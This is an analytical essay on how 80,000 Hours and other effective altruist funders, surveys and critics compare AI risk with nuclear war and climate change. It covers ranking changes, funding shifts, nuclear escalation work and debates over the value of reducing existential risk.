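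Dividing the budget also limits the damage one mistaken study can do. Research that matters only to longtermists can redirect at most $50 million. The final part goes to proven programmes such as malaria prevention, so new estimates of the three risks don't affect it.

The shares are a matter of judgement, and changing them can move more money than new research does. A donor who becomes ten percentage points less confident in longtermism would move $10 million, more than they would in response to either study. Dividing the budget strictly can also leave good projects unfunded. Suppose preventing a war would cost $5 million and is worth $3 million to the donor's longtermist goals and another $3 million to their present-day goals. The project would cost too much for either part of the budget alone, but splitting the cost evenly would serve both goals.

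## What have effective altruist organisations and their critics concluded?

The main effective altruist organisations rank AI risk above nuclear war and climate change, but they agree much less about how large the gap should be. Some funders still pay for nuclear and climate work, and members of the movement disagree sharply about climate change.

### 80,000 Hours' current ranking

80,000 Hours publishes the best-known ranking. Small Wars Journal (2026) reproduced its order in January. Power-seeking AI systems came first, followed by the danger that a few people use AI to seize and keep power, and then engineered pandemics. A group of newer, more speculative problems came fourth and conflict between great powers fifth. Next were the suffering of farmed animals, the suffering of wild animals and health in poor countries. Climate change came ninth and last.

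80,000 Hours no longer lists nuclear weapons separately, because it now counts them as part of great power conflict. It thinks every problem on its list, including the one in ninth place, is far more pressing than most of the problems people work on.

80,000 Hours labels both nuclear weapons and climate change "Recommended" in separate profiles, but considers them less pressing than its highest priorities. It puts the existential risk from nuclear war at about 0.01% and considers the harm to people alive today a comparable reason to work on the problem. Much of its case for nuclear work would therefore remain even if research proved that humanity would survive any nuclear war. It describes warming as hugely destructive and unusually easy to make progress on, because people can measure emissions. It ranks climate change lower mainly because so many others already work on it and because it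 is less likely to cause extinction.

80,000 Hours is "pretty sure" that its ranking of problems is wrong in some ways. It says AI would stand out less to someone who rejected its main assumptions, including its concern for future generations and its belief that AI may soon be able to learn as wide a range of tasks as a person can (artificial general intelligence, or AGI). But it thinks AI and pandemics would plausibly still come first for someone who cared only about people alive today and expected AGI by 2030.

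### How the ranking changed

80,000 Hours' founders began with global poverty in 2009, then looked at factory farming and later at threats to future generations. The table shows the main changes since then.

| Date | Change | Main reasons 80,000 Hours gave |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | AI becomes a top problem, alongside pandemics | AI could transform the world, and was advancing faster than expected |
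| October 2024 | Climate change leaves the top group | More funding, lower expected warming, low risk of extinction |
| April 2025 | The organisation concentrates on AGI | AGI might arrive within a decade |
| June 2025 | AI-enabled power grabs join the list near the top | New dangers as AI advances |
| June 2025 | Nuclear weapons become part of great power conflict | Simpler presentation |

Research probably had the clearest effect on 80,000 Hours' nuclear profile. Hilton and McIntyre (2016) wrote in *Nuclear war* that nuclear weapons pose "some unknown risk of human extinction". According to a comment in *Nuclear weapons problem profile*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, a later version put the chance of losing humanity's long-term potential at 30%, probably meaning the chance if a large nuclear war happened. 80,000 Hours' present estimates imply about 0.1%. It supports the lower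 figure with Rodriguez's work on survivors and with models in which much of the southern hemisphere can still grow food, and it suspects that other forecasters overestimate nuclear winter.

AI progress had little influence on that revision. In the same discussion, Cotton-Barratt found it striking how rarely the profile mentioned AI, and tentatively guessed that dangers linked to AI might account for most of the risk of nuclear war over the next 30 years.

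The climate estimates fell too. In 2022, 80,000 Hours put the direct risk of extinction from climate change at about 1 in 10,000 and the indirect risk at no more than 1 in 1,000. It now puts the direct risk at less than 1 in 1,000,000 and the indirect risk at about 1 in 10,000. In its climate profile, 80,000 Hours still describes climate change as more than ten times less likely than nuclear war to cause extinction, although its estimate of the indirect climate risk now equals its whole estimate for nuclear war. The comparison seems to be left over from the older version.

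80,000 Hours explained in *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* (2024) why it had moved climate change out of the top group. Annual climate finance had nearly doubled, from about $640 billion to $1.265 trillion. Existing policies pointed to about 2.7°C of warming by 2100, compared with 3.9°C under the policies of 2014. One study that 80,000 Hours cites projects 83 million extra deaths by 2100 with 4.1°C of warming, but 9 million with 2.4°C.

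80,000 Hours accepted that climate work was probably more tractable than some of its top problems, but did not think this made up for the other differences. It also expected climate change to remain much better funded than those problems even if politics reversed the trend in funding, for example if Donald Trump were elected. Trump won, and global climate finance still reached an estimated $2.1 trillion in 2025.

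Most of these reasons concern what governments and companies had done about climate change. Another was better climate science, which made extreme warming look less likely. AI progress was not among the reasons.

### Has a single study ever changed the ranking?

No single study is known to have changed where 80,000 Hours ranks nuclear war or climate change. Halstead's report came out after the 2022 climate profile and before the lower estimates, so it may have influenced them. But the October 2024 update lists it only as further reading, and 80,000 Hours' figure for direct risk is at most a tenth of Halstead's.

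Arden Koehler, then website director at 80,000 Hours, described how the ranking works in a forum discussion, *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*. Koehler treated the old list as a prior, surveyed staff and outside advisers, and made the final decision without a formula. Research for a new article sometimes changed the ranking, but more often the ranking changed first, in response to surveys, feedback or world events, and the article followed.

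80,000 Hours used to publish numerical scores, but dropped them because staff didn't think they were basing their views on the numbers. This is honest and avoids false precision, but it also means outsiders can't work out how much a particular study affected the ranking, or how strong a study would have to be to change a problem's position.

One set of data did have a large effect on 80,000 Hours, though it was about health rather than catastrophes. Ord showed Benjamin Todd, a co-founder, a comparison of how much ill health different treatments prevent per dollar, and 80,000 Hours says this eventually led Todd to start the organisation. In the comparison, the best treatments were about 15,000 times as cost-effective as the worst. Mistakes in the analysis had exaggerated the top result, but the best treatments stayed at the top after researchers corrected the mistakes. The figures came from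 randomised trials, which nobody can run on nuclear war or an AI takeover.

### What happens when a page falls behind

80,000 Hours announced in *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) that it would concentrate on helping the world through the transition to AGI. It no longer actively investigates problems unrelated to advanced AI, and warns that its views on them are unlikely to stay current.

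Some of its pages are out of date. The nuclear profile still describes the expiry of New START in February 2026 as a future event. It also gives philanthropic spending on AI risk as at least $50 million a year, while the climate profile gives a total of $10–50 million. Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. The nuclear profile concludes that AI risk is probably more neglected than nuclear risk, but donors now give about 40 times as much to AI safety as to nuclear work.

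An unchanged nuclear ranking therefore does not show that 80,000 Hours has examined the latest research and found it unimportant. One critic complained that the new strategy implies the work of comparing causes is finished. Koehler replied that organisations trying to do good have always needed to choose an intermediate goal. That is a fair defence of specialising, but donors who rely on the list still need someone to keep comparing AI with other causes.

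### What the funders did

Coefficient Giving has greatly expanded its AI funding since 2024, while nuclear security has lost its largest donor, the MacArthur Foundation. MacArthur decided in 2020 to stop funding the field and spent its last grant money there in 2023. Christian Ruhl, a researcher at Founders Pledge, estimated in an interview with 80,000 Hours that its withdrawal would cut annual nuclear philanthropy from about $47 million to $32 million.

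That is a fall of 32%, smaller than the 45% Ord mentioned. If nothing else changed, it would make the next dollar about 47% more valuable, rather than 80%. Whether anything else changed depends partly on why the foundation left, and 80,000 Hours' profile reports the exit but doesn't explain it. If the foundation left only because it preferred other causes, good opportunities remain for new donors. If it left because its grants were achieving little, its departure is also evidence that the problem is hard to solve, and the next dollar may be worth no more than before.

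Other funders have stayed. Longview Philanthropy has a programme that aims to grant $10 million to reduce existential risks from nuclear weapons, which is nearly a third of a year's giving on Ruhl's figures. Founders Pledge, which encourages entrepreneurs to promise part of their wealth to charity, runs one fund for climate change and another for global catastrophic risks. These funders act more like portfolio managers than like a small donor looking for the single best use of $1,000.

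### Ruhl's case for nuclear work

Ruhl, who manages the Founders Pledge fund for catastrophic risks, argues that spending of about $30 million a year leaves valuable work undone. Much of the expected harm from nuclear war comes from the largest wars, which would be disproportionately worse than small ones, partly because of nuclear winter. Yet donors fund very little work on preventing a limited war from escalating that far. Ruhl calls this combination of importance and neglect a "philanthropic jackpot".

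Most nuclear work aims to stop the first weapon from going off. Ruhl compares this to preventing car crashes with traffic lights and driving licences, and wants donors to also fund the equivalent of seat belts and airbags, such as a hotline that leaders would actually use after an accidental launch. In 2001, an American spy plane made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan after fighter jets flew too close to it. Chinese leaders did not answer repeated American attempts to reach them. Ruhl suggests funding research into how Chinese officials see hotlines, and informal talks between experts from the two countries.

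Ruhl thinks such work is becoming more urgent because China is building up its arsenal and AI may speed up conventional war. If a crisis that would once have lasted two weeks took only two hours, somebody like Arkhipov might not have time to stop a launch. But Ruhl accepts that either development could also make war less likely.

The usual objection is that preventing any nuclear war matters more than preparing for the worst one, because every large nuclear war starts with a first explosion. If there is a 20% chance of a nuclear war this century, and a quarter of such wars become full-scale exchanges, the chance of a full-scale exchange is 5% and the chance of a smaller war is 15%.

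| Action | Full-scale war | Smaller war |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 15% |
| Halve the chance that a war starts | 2.5% | 7.5% |
| Halve the chance that a war grows | 2.5% | 17.5% |

Both actions prevent the same number of full-scale wars, but only prevention makes smaller wars less likely, so prevention is better when the two are equally easy. Ruhl argues that limiting escalation is easier, because nearly all the money already goes to prevention and a few million dollars could greatly expand work on escalation. If each doubling of spending achieved about the same proportional reduction, and prevention received ten times as much money, the next dollar would cut the chance of a full-scale war ten times as much when spent on limiting escalation as when spent on prevention.

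That is a good argument for funding some of this work, but only if the projects are tractable. The unanswered calls in 2001 show why better communication is needed and why it may be hard to achieve. Some people also fear that planning to limit a nuclear war makes starting one seem more acceptable. Ruhl denies wanting to legitimise nuclear weapons and sees the work as a second layer of protection in case deterrence fails.

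### What members of the movement think

Rethink Priorities regularly surveys people in the effective altruism movement. Global health and poverty was the clear top priority in the first survey, in 2015. Support for most causes grew until about 2020. According to *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, average ratings have risen since 2022 only for AI risk and animal welfare. Nuclear security and climate change both fell between 2020 and 2024, and climate change reached its lowest rating on record.

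Respondents were split over climate change, which the averages don't show. *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, Rethink Priorities' digest of the results, reports that over a third of respondents rated it near the top, while a similar share thought it should get little or no funding. Still, at least half of respondents thought that each cause in the survey, including climate change, should get significant resources or more. They disagree mainly about whether climate change should be a top priority, and there is no majority for that. The digest also says that nuclear security reached a record low in 2024, as climate change did, but the survey report lists only climate change and mental health as being at record lows.

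AI risk rose in the ratings while the technology was progressing rapidly, but average ratings can't show how many people changed their minds. The averages would shift in the same way if people who cared most about climate change left the movement, or if people worried about AI joined it.

### Is climate change undervalued?

The 2019 essay *Does climate change deserve more attention within EA* argued that the movement had unjustly neglected climate change. Its author accepted that warming was probably not an existential risk by itself, but thought the movement should treat it as something that multiplies other risks.

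The argument resumed when 80,000 Hours published its 2022 profile of climate change. In the forum discussion *Climate change problem profile*, the climate grantmaker Johannes Ackva objected to the claim that the indirect risk was at most ten times the direct risk. He argued that climate change could have a tiny chance of causing extinction directly but a much larger effect on other dangers, for example by provoking bioterrorism over climate injustice or spreading instability through South Asia. 80,000 Hours has since dropped the tenfold limit, so Ackva was right about the ratio, although the estimates of both risks have fallen.

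Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, was so uncertain about the future that he put nuclear, biological and climate risks in roughly the same tier. He preferred to look for neglected and solvable projects within each rather than refine the ranking. He also worried more about sudden shocks to the food supply than about average harvests.

Halstead replied that if AI, pandemics and nuclear war would do much more direct damage than warming, they would probably do more indirect damage too. Food prices rose by about 200% between 2004 and 2011, far more than any rise Halstead had seen projected from climate change. Bad water pricing and Sri Lanka's ban on chemical fertiliser also make societies less stable, but few people would call either a top priority. Another commenter answered that farming might cope with warming alone but fail if supply chains,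 finance and great-power relations were in crisis at the same time.

Some people argue that uncertainty should make us more worried about climate change, because the unlikely outcomes are so terrible. 80,000 Hours replies that the same is true of AI and pandemics, and that scientists have studied and modelled the climate much more thoroughly than either. This is a strong reply for deciding which risk to rank first, because it doesn't require certainty that climate change is safe.

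One reader asked Belfield whether climate change was a third as likely as biological risks to cause extinction indirectly, equally likely or three times as likely. That was the right question, because a donor can't act on the word "undervalued" without some idea of how undervalued climate change is. Climate change already gets hundreds of times as much philanthropic money as nuclear war. Even if the two are equally dangerous, Belfield's approach therefore supports neglected projects, such as research on food shocks, better than it supports climate spending in general.

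Ackva's advice also shows that someone can criticise the estimate without recommending a career in climate change. Ackva told 80,000 Hours that technology and policy may largely determine the path of emissions within 10 to 15 years. Someone starting work now might therefore become most useful only after the best opportunities have passed.

### Thin evidence and long futures

Thorstad, who criticised the argument that AI will seek power, also argues that longtermists overstate the value of reducing existential risk. Their largest estimates assume that if humanity survives this century, it will probably survive for a very long time. Suppose instead that every century carries the same risk:

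> expected number of future centuries = (1 − risk) ÷ risk

If the risk is 1 in 6 per century, humanity can expect to survive five more centuries, and removing all of this century's risk raises that to six. If the risk is 1 in 1,000 per century, removing this century's risk raises the figure from 999 to 1,000. Making one century perfectly safe gains only one century on average in both cases, because the danger returns in the next. This is a large benefit, but far smaller than the million generations in 80,000 Hours' simple calculation.

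Koehler said that 80,000 Hours had discussed Thorstad's arguments and agreed that reducing existential risk is probably not of "astronomical" value, but still thought it very valuable. A university teacher in the same forum discussion thought this understated the problem, arguing that more plausible assumptions seriously weaken some of the calculations that put existential risk far ahead of every other cause.

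The main reply to Thorstad is that the risk may not stay constant. If well-designed AI made later centuries much safer, surviving this one could be worth far more than one extra century. This is possible, but it relies on the many premises that Rethink Priorities identified.

Thorstad's argument reduces the value of preventing an existential catastrophe by the same proportion whether the cause is nuclear war or AI, so it doesn't by itself put nuclear war above AI. But it makes deaths among people alive today count for relatively more, and nuclear war ranks much higher on that measure. A donor who finds Thorstad persuasive should therefore pay more attention to new studies of famine and heat deaths.

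80,000 Hours itself says it draws on "a modest amount of research" to answer a huge question. The evidence is thinnest on the points that matter most to its ranking, such as whether civilisation would recover from a nuclear war and whether AI systems would try to take power.

### How much is agreement worth?

Critics also point out that many of the people who agree about these risks know each other and read the same work. One participant in the discussion with Koehler noted that 80,000 Hours listed six outside advisers, all closely connected to effective altruism and longtermism. Ord was one of them. Halstead did research for Ord's book and later for MacAskill's. MacAskill co-founded 80,000 Hours and set up Forethought, one of the groups whose advice 80,000 Hours uses for its ranking. Rodriguez, whose research supports the nuclear profile, later joined 80,000 Hours as a podcast host.

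These researchers' agreement counts for less than it would if they had worked separately, as is true of agreement among several papers from one research group. But this doesn't show that the estimates are wrong. People who take a subject seriously tend to meet, and several of these researchers have lowered the movement's estimates of nuclear and climate risk.

Koehler answered that the six were only a sample of the many people who gave advice. 80,000 Hours would ideally consult people who share its values and know the subject. Koehler said the main difficulty was finding credible experts willing to give their time, and that people who shared the organisation's values were usually keener to help. This explains how the group of advisers formed, but it also confirms that the advice comes disproportionately from people who already agree with the organisation about what matters.

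The best available check on the movement's ranking comes from the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, few of whom had ties to effective altruism. They too ranked AI above nuclear war as a cause of extinction, though by a much smaller margin than Ord's estimates of existential risk imply. For catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity, they ranked nuclear war above AI.
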